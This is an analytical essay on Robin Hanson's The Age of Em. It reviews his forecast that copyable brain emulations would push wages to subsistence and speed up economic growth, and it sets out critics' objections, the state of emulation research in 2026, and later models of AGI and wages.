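# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em and the case for subsistence wages in an economy of copied minds

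## What the book assumes: copyable minds before artificial intelligence

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts what would happen if engineers could scan a human brain, run it as software and copy that software like any other file. He calls each running copy an "em", short for emulation. He concludes that copying would drive wages down to the cost of running a mind, that the economy would double every few weeks or months, and that ordinary humans would earn no wages and live off what they own.

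Economists seldom write about brain scanning, and Hanson's training partly explains why he does. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, and he worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He first made the book's argument in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, where he called ems "uploads" and already predicted falling wages. Between 1998 and 2001 he worked on a paper that puts machine labor into a standard model of economic growth. The 2016 book extended the scenario to cities, law, politics and romance. A revised 2018 paperback added four sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

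### How Hanson forecasts

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, then asks what standard findings in physics, computer science and economics imply for each area of life in a world with ems. Where theory doesn't settle a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. He usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

Hanson is forecasting this future, not recommending it. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson says he looks first for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it", since people need to know where the future is heading before they can sensibly decide where to push it. This makes his claims harder to refute than they look, because someone who objects that governments would ban the copying of minds has not contradicted him.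 He grants that strong global coordination could stop it, and adds that enforcement would take heavy surveillance. But he assumes that societies will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many people would find lamentable.

Hanson also estimated how often his analysis would prove useful, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes the figures in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016). Hanson expected the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% whether or not they held. Both figures are minimums, so they establish little, but taken at face value they imply that the assumptions have about a one-in-three chance of holding. In a later blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson quotes the book's second figure as 5%, which would halve that chance.

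### What an em is

An em is a computer model of one particular human brain, accurate enough to think and behave as that person would. It must be an emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model that matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, whereas a simulation may match them by any means. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary can reproduce the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

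Making an em requires three technologies. A scanner must record the brain's cells and their connections in enough spatial and chemical detail. Neuroscientists must have a model, for each kind of cell, of how incoming signals change its state and what signals it sends. And a computer must be fast and cheap enough to run all the cell models together. Nobody has to understand how the whole brain thinks. In the 1994 essay, Hanson compared the job to "porting" a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works if she knows the language it is written in.

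The economics depends on people being able to copy such a model. Given blank hardware, a new em starts with all the memories and skills of the original and then diverges, so nobody has to pay to raise or train it. Hanson uses "clan" for all the em copies descended from one scanned human, and "spur" for a copy that someone makes for a short task and then ends or retires. He expects spurs to do most em work, often in tasks that last about an hour of the em's own time.

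Copying also links ems to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. A subsistence wage is the lowest pay a worker can survive on. For an em, that is enough to cover the rent of its computer hardware plus energy, cooling and other utilities. Hanson expects the em economy to be Malthusian, meaning that the number of workers grows until income per worker falls to about subsistence level.

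People can run ems at different speeds. A "kilo-em" thinks at 1,000 times human speed and a "milli-em" at a thousandth of it. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. An hour of em thought therefore costs about the same whether it takes an hour on the clock or a few seconds.

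People in Hanson's scenario cannot redesign an em, because brains are complex and nobody understands them well. He allows only a limited set of tweaks, many of which Alexander likens to psychiatric drugs. This restriction keeps ems psychologically human, so Hanson can apply to them what researchers know about tired workers or the ages at which careers peak. He gave this as his reason for choosing ems in an interview about ten years after the book, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He said that the space of possible AIs is vast, and that brain emulations are much easier to predict than the rest because people already know so much about brains. The restriction also stops anyone from turning a scanned brain into something so much better that human-like labor loses its value.

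Alexander doubts that the restriction would hold. He expects employers to find tweaks that fix an em's attention on its task, or that give a boss control of its reward centers, until the workers are barely human. Hanson's inferences from human psychology would then no longer be justified. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that rest breaks, wandering attention and personal attachments help people work, so competition would preserve much of what Alexander expects it to remove. That is plausible for the early years of an em economy, the only period Hanson claims to describe, but less plausible once employers have had time to experiment on copies.

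### Why ems would have to come first

Ems would find few jobs if software could already do all human work, so Hanson assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, leaving em labor in demand for a substantial era. He guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century, but in the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* he wrote that his premise would hold even if they took many centuries, as long as human-level AI by the usual methods took longer.

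Hanson's reasoning goes back to 1994, when he argued that designing an intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Hardware improves in the meantime, so computers with the raw power of a brain could be on sale well before anyone knows how to program them to think. The quickest way to get good software would then be to copy the software already in people's heads.

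For the book, Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come toward human ability over the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Alexander's best objection is that Hanson held forecasts for AI and emulation to different standards. Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which put human-level AI less than 50 years away, in favor of conversations. For emulation, as far as Alexander could tell, he asked no neuroscientist for a date and relied on a few enthusiastic futurists. Alexander also questioned the constant pace, since a richer world with more researchers ought to move faster. Hanson had cited a study to show that extra research money increases progress much less than proportionately, but Alexander looked it up and found that it dealt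 with government funding of agricultural research and its effect on crops.

He also argued more broadly that engineers have not needed to copy biology. They built cars without imitating muscle, aircraft without flapping wings, and power stations without reproducing the chemistry of cells. The porting analogy partly answers this, because copying a brain does not require understanding it. But the copy must still capture every detail that matters, and in 2016 the leading project to model a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons, was unwilling to make bold claims that its model behaved like one. Hanson did not contest the matter very hard. He claimed more expertise on what would follow from cheap ems than on how likely they were to come first.

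Other critics accepted that ems would come first but denied that it mattered. They argued that a million brilliant ems, each thinking at a million times human speed, would complete ordinary AI almost at once, ending the age of em before it began. Hanson replied that three centuries of AI research at past rates equal twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every fifteen years. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. With monthly doublings, that takes ten calendar months, but he expects typical ems to run fast enough to fit a century-long career into one doubling, so they would experience at least a thousand years. The million fast researchers would also cost as much as a trillion at human speed, and the economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could pay for them. He added that, where economists have measured it, progress rises with something like the square root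 of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make about ten times the progress.

The replies about research costs are good, but the number of doublings depends on where the count starts. If ordinary AI is nearly finished when ems appear, very few doublings are left.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* Hanson defends a weaker premise. He argues that software has been gaining on human workers partly because chips keep improving and brains do not, an advantage that would disappear with ems because they would run on the same chips. Mental work is also extremely varied, and he thinks it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent a single system that does nearly all of it. He therefore expects ems to win back many jobs whenever they arrive, and thinks the scenario would stay relevant even if they earned only 10% of world income. He raised his unconditional estimate to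 80%. The argument no longer depends on AI being less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, but it does depend on ems being about as cheap to run as the software they compete with, and he gives little reason to expect that.

### How the premise stands in late 2026

Brain emulation has advanced since 2016, but from a low base. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The most progress has been in mapping the brain's wiring. Reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans* and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording what neurons do is much harder. No method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by their coauthor Max Schons, puts the record at about half of a worm's neurons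 for a few minutes. Modelers need such recordings to set the parameters of their cell models, so those models are holding back the rest of emulation.

Computing power does not fill the gap. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. But as Schons explains, they had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

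In fruit flies, too, a map of the neurons has not yet led to a working emulation. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of an adult male fly's nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the code he could find and wrote, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demos did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber demo worked on only one song. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, not the next few years.

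In the ten years since the book, ordinary AI has plainly covered far more of the distance to human ability than the 2.5 to 5% implied by the pace Hanson's informants reported. Brain mappers now depend on AI to trace neurons through their images, so AI is helping to build emulation, the reverse of what Hanson's order would suggest. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* (2026), a memo on the web forum LessWrong whose author worked on it with an AI model, puts human-level AI probably five to ten years away and finds emulation unlikely to come first. It estimates that a human emulation would take about a year or more even with superintelligent help, because someone would still have to fix, slice or expand, and image the tissue. Running one em at human speed would then occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. That number could fall, but at that level ems would be far more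 expensive than Hanson assumes.

Hanson has since weakened his claims for the em scenario. When the text generator GPT-3 was in the news, he guessed in *When Will Computers Be Smarter Than Humans?* that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. In the Info-Tech interview he said that ems are "not obviously the first kind of AI" to expect, though he still saw "a substantial chance" that they would be first at human level. He also feared that the em future would arrive later than he had hoped. He defended the book by a much lower standard than his old 80%, arguing that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one of them.

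The evidence now weighs heavily against Hanson's assumption that ems will come before AI. Whether his other conclusions still hold depends on which properties of ems they rely on. People can copy any software and run it as fast as they are willing to pay for, so conclusions that need only copying and speed apply equally to AI programs that do human jobs. But only brains are hard to redesign, so if AI comes first, Hanson loses his grounds for expecting workers in the new economy to tire, marry and retire much as people do.

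## How copying drives wages down to the cost of running a mind

Hanson's wage argument depends mainly on copying. Human psychology matters only in setting how little pay a copy will accept. Even Caplan, one of the book's harshest critics, wrote in an Econlib post that he almost completely agreed with Hanson that wages for humans and robots alike will fall to subsistence, because intelligent machines will be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for workers. When the book came out, Caplan wrote that Malthus's model had been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans but would finally apply once people could copy minds like software. He disagrees with Hanson about how the ems would live.

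### The contract lawyer

Hanson explained the mechanism in 1994 using the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more ems like her, and she will keep her own possessions, spouse and job, so the copy must start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it would if its income covered some minimum standard of living. Nobody has to give the copy money, because a lender can pay for its hardware and collect repayment from its wages. The copy will still be glad to exist as long as the remainder covers that minimum.

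The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after that. Each adds a lawyer to the market and lowers pay a little, and copying stops only when pay reaches the lowest wage that any capable em will accept. Most ems could refuse to take part without changing the outcome, because each willing em can supply as many lawyers as clients will hire. There only need to be enough willing ems that they can't collude. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their work even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

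In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines that an em costs $10 a year to run while the market pays $100. To see who gains, suppose also that clients spend a fixed $100,000 a year on contracts and that the $10 includes loan payments on the hardware.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly pay | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $90 |
| 2,000 | $50 | $40 |
| 5,000 | $20 | $10 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $0 |

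The first extra copy makes a profit of nearly $90 a year, which it shares with whoever financed it. As more lenders and copies compete for the work, that profit passes to the clients, who get ten times as much legal work for the same money. All of the $100,000 then goes to the owners of the hardware and the power supply. If no capable em will work for less than $20, copying stops at 5,000 lawyers. If one capable em will accept $12, her copies undercut the rest and the number rises to about 8,300.

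The lawyers as a group would be better off if they stopped copying themselves, but each has a reason to continue. The 1,001st lawyer lowers everyone's pay by about ten cents, so the existing thousand together lose about $100. That is more than the $90 the new copy earns after costs, so a united profession would not allow the copy. But the em who makes it bears only ten cents of the loss herself. In a passage that Caplan quotes, the book assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other.

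Bill Woolsey, commenting on one of Caplan's posts, asked why anyone would want so many ems. He argued that Malthus relied on sexual desire to increase the population, that nothing comparable drives ems to multiply, and that it would be irrational to build hardware just because the software is free. In the lawyer example, the motive is profit, since somebody gains by paying for one more lawyer as long as she earns over $10.

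Hanson expected some jobs to be safe from ems for a while. Early ems would lack ordinary bodies, so he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, and many copies of one mind might think too much alike for creative trades. A lack of trained ems would protect a trade only temporarily, because lenders would finance copies to learn it if the pay were high enough. Most of the extra pay for talent would eventually disappear, since the most gifted em could be copied as often as any other. Employers who now hire few lawyers because of the expense would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

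### How far wages fall

Once ems made from 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, wages could then be as high as $40. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in a 2016 review of the book, thought the difference between earning 1% and 50% more than subsistence was important, and took Hanson to be hinting at 50%. At 50%, an em in the example could spend a third of its pay, or $5 a year, as it liked, compared with ten cents a year at 1%.

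Training costs could hold pay above running costs. A software company charges more than it costs to make one more copy because it has to recover the cost of writing the program, and Hanson expects clans to do the same. He explained on his blog that a clan pays for an em's training and marketing in return for a fraction of her wages, so she cannot take a job that pays only her running costs. One reader objected that a single defector would ruin this scheme, because a copy facing deletion would accept a wage lower than her clan demands, and her own copies would then undercut everyone else. Hanson answered that clans without such contracts go bankrupt. This gives clans a reason to want the contracts, but it doesn't explain how they would enforce them on a copy they have already trained. The margin above running costs depends on that enforcement, much as a publisher's margin depends on copyright,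 and it mostly repays costs the clan has already incurred.

Even under the fiercest competition, the best clan at a task can also earn a little extra by charging for the difference between its productivity and the runner-up's. In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates that the best of ten billion people at a given task is just over 3% more productive than the second best. For an em on a 70-hour week, that would allow about 20 minutes of extra leisure a day. He considers this an underestimate. If the gaps between clans were more like those between the world's richest people, about 10%, the best em could take roughly an extra hour a day. He expects nearly all ems to belong to the best clan in their line of work, so he treats this extra leisure as typical.

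### Selection for ems who accept low pay

In the lawyers' market, copying stopped at $20 or at $12 because of what the ems wanted from life. Hanson calls this a values limit, the point at which almost no capable em finds copies worth making at the going wage. The subsistence limit is lower, and an em reaches it when any further cut in its living standard would reduce its productivity so much that it could not afford even the lower standard. Hanson admits that if values stayed fixed, wages would stop falling before they reached subsistence, since few people who would make productive ems are willing to work for subsistence today.

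He expects selection to weaken the values limit. Lenders finance copies of the em who accepts $12 and not of the one who insists on $20, so before long most lawyers have the first one's values. Such a process takes many generations among humans, because children take years to raise and often reject their parents' outlook, but a copy is ready for work at once and shares its original's values exactly. Investors would speed up the process by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who are most likely to repay their loans. Selection would also favor ems who are relaxed about ending. Some jobs are likely to fail and leave the copy unable to pay its rent, and an em who regards ending as no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take jobs that others refuse.

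Hanson expects selection to favor whatever gives a line of copies the best long-term return, so the most miserable or most prolific ems need not win. An em who copies herself just because she likes having copies will multiply for a while and then lose ground to those who invest more carefully. He expects ems to keep time off if it pays for itself and to lose only the "frills" that don't.

The argument assumes that ability and modest demands can go together. If the best lawyers all insisted on free time, selecting for skill would work against selecting for low pay. But investors need only one excellent lawyer who is content with little, and they would probably find her among billions of people.

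### What subsistence means for an em

An em at subsistence has little free time. Hanson expects it to work perhaps 12 hours of each day it experiences. Using spurs, copies that typically last no longer than a workday, cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although what a spur learns is lost. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well for one night. Her employer runs a copy of the rested surgeon until it tires, deletes it after the operation and starts another copy, and never has to pay for a second night's sleep. One vacation can be reused in the same way.

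Material life is much better. Hanson says poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, grime or sudden unexpected death. Virtual comforts cost little, and retirement is cheap because slower ems cost less to run. At a thousandth of normal speed, the $10 em could live on a cent a year. McCluskey thinks such ems could just as well be called rich people with high living expenses.

### Bans and minimum wages

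Governments might try to keep wages up by restricting copying. Hanson answers that this would take global coordination and heavy surveillance. He had already argued in 1994 that a national ban would only move the work to another country, and that even a world government would face hidden copying. Delay might also make things worse. Hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the change would be more sudden, and the first few ems could fill almost every job before others had a chance. He thought politicians would do better to tax ems and copies and pay the proceeds to people who lost out, though he noted that, counted per copy, this would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

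The point about other countries is stronger than the one about hiding. In the example, it takes ten times as many lawyers to bring pay down from $100 to $10, and computers on that scale use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, which would make them hard to hide. A ban could still hold wages up if it missed a few secret ems, but not if one large country refused to join.

A minimum wage would also make it profitable to enslave ems. Hanson bases this argument on the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2006 that nobody gains by enslaving a man unless a free man's wage is well above the cost of feeding and housing him. Serfdom had died out in crowded Europe by 1300, but it took hold in Russia in the 16th century, after gunpowder had opened the steppe to settlement and made labor scarce. If the law holds em wages at $100 a year, anyone who copies an em against its will and runs it on a secret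 computer gains $90 a year. Finding such computers would mean continually inspecting every object that might contain one. Hanson's remedy is to let wages fall to near subsistence, where slavery earns almost nothing.

Hanson's own estimates weaken the case for this remedy. If wages settle at four times running costs, a thief still makes $30 a year on each em that costs $10 a year to run. This is true even if most of that margin normally goes to repay training, because the thief steals a copy that someone else has trained and keeps the whole margin. In the 1994 essay, Hanson warned that an em who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working in hidden places.

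### Slavery and pain

Slavery would not raise wages above subsistence, since an enslaved em costs as much to run as a free one, but it would matter greatly to the ems. Caplan thinks a large majority of them would effectively be slaves with little human personality, and he gave his reasons in July 2016. Most people, he argued, would not see ems as human, and the law would follow their feelings. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that the owner doesn't know how much they can do.

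Caplan had explained that last step in a June post. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his workers, so high quotas backfire when abilities are unknown. But copies of one em have the same ability, so an owner could put a few dozen under life-or-death pressure, measure what they achieve, and demand exactly that from all the others.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. Ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody motivates those people with torture. Caplan answered that the research on this covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, worked in fear of death, and built a bomb quickly. He admits that this is only one example, and it cannot show how much of their speed came from fear.

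In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights that can be combined in several ways. Under full control, an owner holds all three and uses pain to force specific actions, as on galleys, in mines and in cotton fields. Under mixed control, more common for domestic servants and skilled workers, enslaved people decide many details of their work and keep some income. An owner can also convert his claim into a debt, leaving the worker free to choose a job and a home, or sell the worker's freedom for a ransom. Full control suits simple tasks better than complex jobs, which need attention and initiative and give a resentful worker more chances for sabotage. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks a lender would earn about as much from an indebted em as an owner would from an enslaved one. He concedes that where the law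 allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job for which full control works best.

Hanson got some of the history wrong. The economist Bradley Hansen pointed out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that slaves were between 25% and 57% of the population of the US South, depending on the state, not about 10%. Hanson had suggested that owners there did not convert slaves into debtors either because credit markets failed or because full control was especially productive on plantations, the explanation he preferred. Hansen noted that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves, which casts doubt on the first explanation but not the second.

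Hanson also argued, in *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the brain, and that the first ems would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless people were killed for their scans. This protects ems only at the start, because it does not bind whoever owns the copies later.

McCluskey argued in a comment on Caplan's July post that a human owner who checked on his workers once a day would see a typical em only once every three or four years of its own life. The overseers would therefore have to be ems, and McCluskey expected them to sympathize with their workers. But in another July post, Caplan observed that plantation owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy, and copying would make such people easy to supply.

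For complex work, the historical evidence favors Hanson's view. But no slave owner could measure a worker's ability by testing copies of him, so that evidence cannot settle what owners of ems would do.

### Docile workers and altered minds

Caplan doesn't think owners would need to torture ems much. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend resources frightening them, and that employers could copy humble workaholics with little personal life. In *Hanson's Predictions*, where he checks five pages of the book, he supposes that such ems would be disturbed by doing a bad job for their human creators, not by events in their own lives.

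Hanson accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hardworking than people today. He points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by analogy with modern people. But he found no research that ranked robot-like workers as the most productive. Personality researchers link docility most strongly to neuroticism, which is associated with lower productivity. Much of the book depends on this point. Caplan judged 80% of the claims he checked to be wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted again and got 63%, or 31% without the objections that assume robot-like ems.

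Alexander worries that employers could make ems docile by tweaking their minds, instead of having to find docile people to copy. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, and its employer can reload a backup if its mind goes wrong. Researchers could test each tweak on thousands of identical copies. Alexander considers a life in which someone else controls the switch to your reward center more abject than ordinary slavery.

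In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that breaks and wandering attention are productive. His example is Alexander himself, who works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to stop Alexander's mind wandering would make him produce more. This argument is about which tweaks would be profitable, and it gives employers no reason to avoid the ones that are. One reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that even a small tweak could matter. If it let an em do the same work with 10% less processing power, that em's copies could take over a whole industry, and the license fees would pay for research into the next tweak.

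## What the growth model shows, and what later economists dispute

The contract-lawyer argument explains why pay in one trade falls to the cost of running a mind, but not what happens across a whole economy, where cheap work in one trade can make work in others more valuable. Hanson addressed that question in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, first circulated in 1998. His model covers any machine that can do a person's job, whether an em or ordinary AI.

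### The production model

Hanson starts from a formula that economists often use to relate output to inputs:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is the rate at which the economy produces goods and services. A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is the stock of ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.25%. The inputs are complements because the formula multiplies them, so more computers or factories make each worker more valuable.

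The model represents machines that can replace people with a second equation, L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is machine labor. Because the two are added, an hour of machine labor is a perfect substitute for an hour of human labor.

In a competitive market, each worker earns the marginal product of labor, the extra output that one more worker adds, which in this formula is αY/L. As long as machines that can replace people cost too much to build, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Wages then rise whenever output grows faster than the population.

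Once machine labor pays, investors can buy either an ordinary computer or a machine worker, and they shift money between the two until both earn the same return. The wage therefore equals the rent of a computer, which has to cover the interest on the purchase price plus the value the computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. Suppose the hardware for one machine worker costs $100,000, investors want a return of 50% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 35% a year. The rent is then $85,000 a year. Two years later it is $42,500, and after ten years about $2,700. A person doing the same job also earns $2,700 and cannot live on it, but that wage still covers the machine's costs because they have fallen just as fast. The formula leaves out the cost of electricity, which in practice would stop the fall at some point.

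### Hanson's numbers

With steady growth, the model gives this growth rate for output:

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of technology, n is the growth rate of population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, n = 1.5%, a = 1%, and computer prices that halve every two years. When machines take over human jobs, labor's exponent of 0.25 moves to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27.

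Before: (0.0100 + 0.0038 + 0.0069) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year

After: (0.0100 + 0.0936) / 0.23 = 45% a year

| Case | α | γ | Output growth | Doubling time | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine labor | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years | rise 2.8% a year |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months | halve every two years |
| Humans keep a 5% share | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months | rise about 30% a year |

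Growth speeds up tenfold for two reasons. The weight on falling computer prices rises from 2% to 27%, which makes the numerator of the growth-rate fraction five times as large. The inputs that investors can build more of also rise from 52% to 77% of the weight, which halves the denominator.

The result depends heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of 4.3% a year with machine labor, no faster than before. If prices halved every four years instead of two, growth would be about 25%.

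In the third case, people want some services only from other people, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. Human workers then receive a fixed share of a rapidly growing total, so their wages rise rapidly while machine wages still fall. This result requires the share to stay fixed, so customers who become a hundred times richer must spend a hundred times as much on human service.

Hanson also tried letting technology improve with accumulated production instead of at a fixed rate. In that version, lowering labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model had no steady growth rate, and growth accelerated endlessly. He kept the fixed rates because they were more conservative. A model this sensitive to a change of 0.01 in one exponent is a poor guide to how fast a real economy would grow.

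### Why wages could rise for a long time first

The simple model moves from no machine labor to machines that can do any job. Hanson's more realistic version ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then move up the ranking. Each job complements all the others, so a computer that takes over bookkeeping lowers the value of human bookkeepers' work but raises the value of all work that depends on good accounts.

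While computers do only a small part of the work, the second effect is larger and human wages rise with the economy. Later, people crowd into the few remaining jobs, and wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages avoid this fall only if the human advantage in the last jobs keeps growing without limit. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore consistent with a later collapse, and are little help in predicting when it might begin.

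The change could also be quick. Hanson assumes that the human advantage is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three-quarters in four years. His equations imply that human wages fall by about a quarter in that time.

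### From 18 months to one month

The book's doubling time is one month, compared with 18 months in the paper. In a year, output would grow by somewhat more than half at the paper's rate and about 4,000-fold at the book's. Part of the gap comes from the paper's cautious assumptions, since raising its exponents by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. But the book's figure is based on two other arguments, which Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016).

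Two arguments address how fast an economy of copied minds could grow. One concerns how fast machines can copy themselves. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson concluded that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. The other argument compares growth in past eras. If the next era outpaces industry by about as much as industry outpaced farming, or farming outpaced foraging, output will double every week to month.

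Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, and pointed out that if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. Hanson replied that one could have made the same case against the jumps to farming and to industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. A city or nation that overcame the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. He expects an em economy to add a few percentage points to annual growth.

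Hanson's reply shows that a large jump in growth is possible, but it doesn't support a doubling time of one month in particular. The printer example is also narrow, because a printer that makes its own parts still needs someone to supply its materials and power. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, looks at whole factories. It estimates that with current physical technology, and AI doing all the mental work, robot factories could copy themselves about once a year, which is close to the figure in Hanson's paper. Forethought thinks doubling times of days or weeks are eventually possible, but only with nanotechnology that does not yet exist.

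Robot output and its growth rate now vary widely by type of robot. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months from a tiny base. They also made 570,000 robotic arms, but that output was doubling only every eight years. These trends depend on human engineers and workers running the factories, so they are not an upper limit on what ems or advanced AI could do.

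### The projection for 2025

An earlier projection offers a rough test of the comparison with past eras. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted separate eras of exponential growth to estimates of world output going back two million years. The growth paper cites this work for a median projection that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which would require growth of 41 to 100% a year.

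In its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected world growth of 3.2% for 2025. Its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* projected 3.1% for 2026, a rate at which the world economy would double in almost 23 years. In its July 2026 update, the IMF described growth as steady but uneven, with demand for AI raising growth in the countries that supply the technology.

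Hanson had warned that the projection was very uncertain, and a median date has even odds of being too early. But growth is now slower than the 4.3% from which his model starts, and he has since moved the date. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he places the shift "sometime in the next few centuries" and still expects the economy to double every few months or faster afterward. The missed projection does not affect the production model, which describes only what happens once machine labor is cheap. It does weaken the book's argument from past eras, which rests on only two earlier jumps.

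### What later models say about wages

Economists have returned to the question as AI has improved, usually by studying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. In their models, AGI greatly raises output, but its effect on wages varies.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each requires. Machines can do the tasks below a line that moves up over time, and only people can do those above it. As the line moves, capital spreads over more tasks while workers crowd into fewer. Labor stays scarce and well paid until there are as many workers on each remaining task as units of capital on each automated one. Beyond that threshold, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital, even though some tasks still need people. If the economy has ten times as much capital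 as labor, it reaches the threshold when machines can do 91% of tasks. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

In this model, the outcome depends on whether investors build capital faster than automation uses it up. With the values used in the simulations, wages can grow forever if the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero and shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, wages collapse. Wages also collapse if machines can eventually do every task. If machines reach that point in five years, wages fall after about three years.

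Two extensions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. If AI also automates research, technical progress can raise wages along with output. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model.

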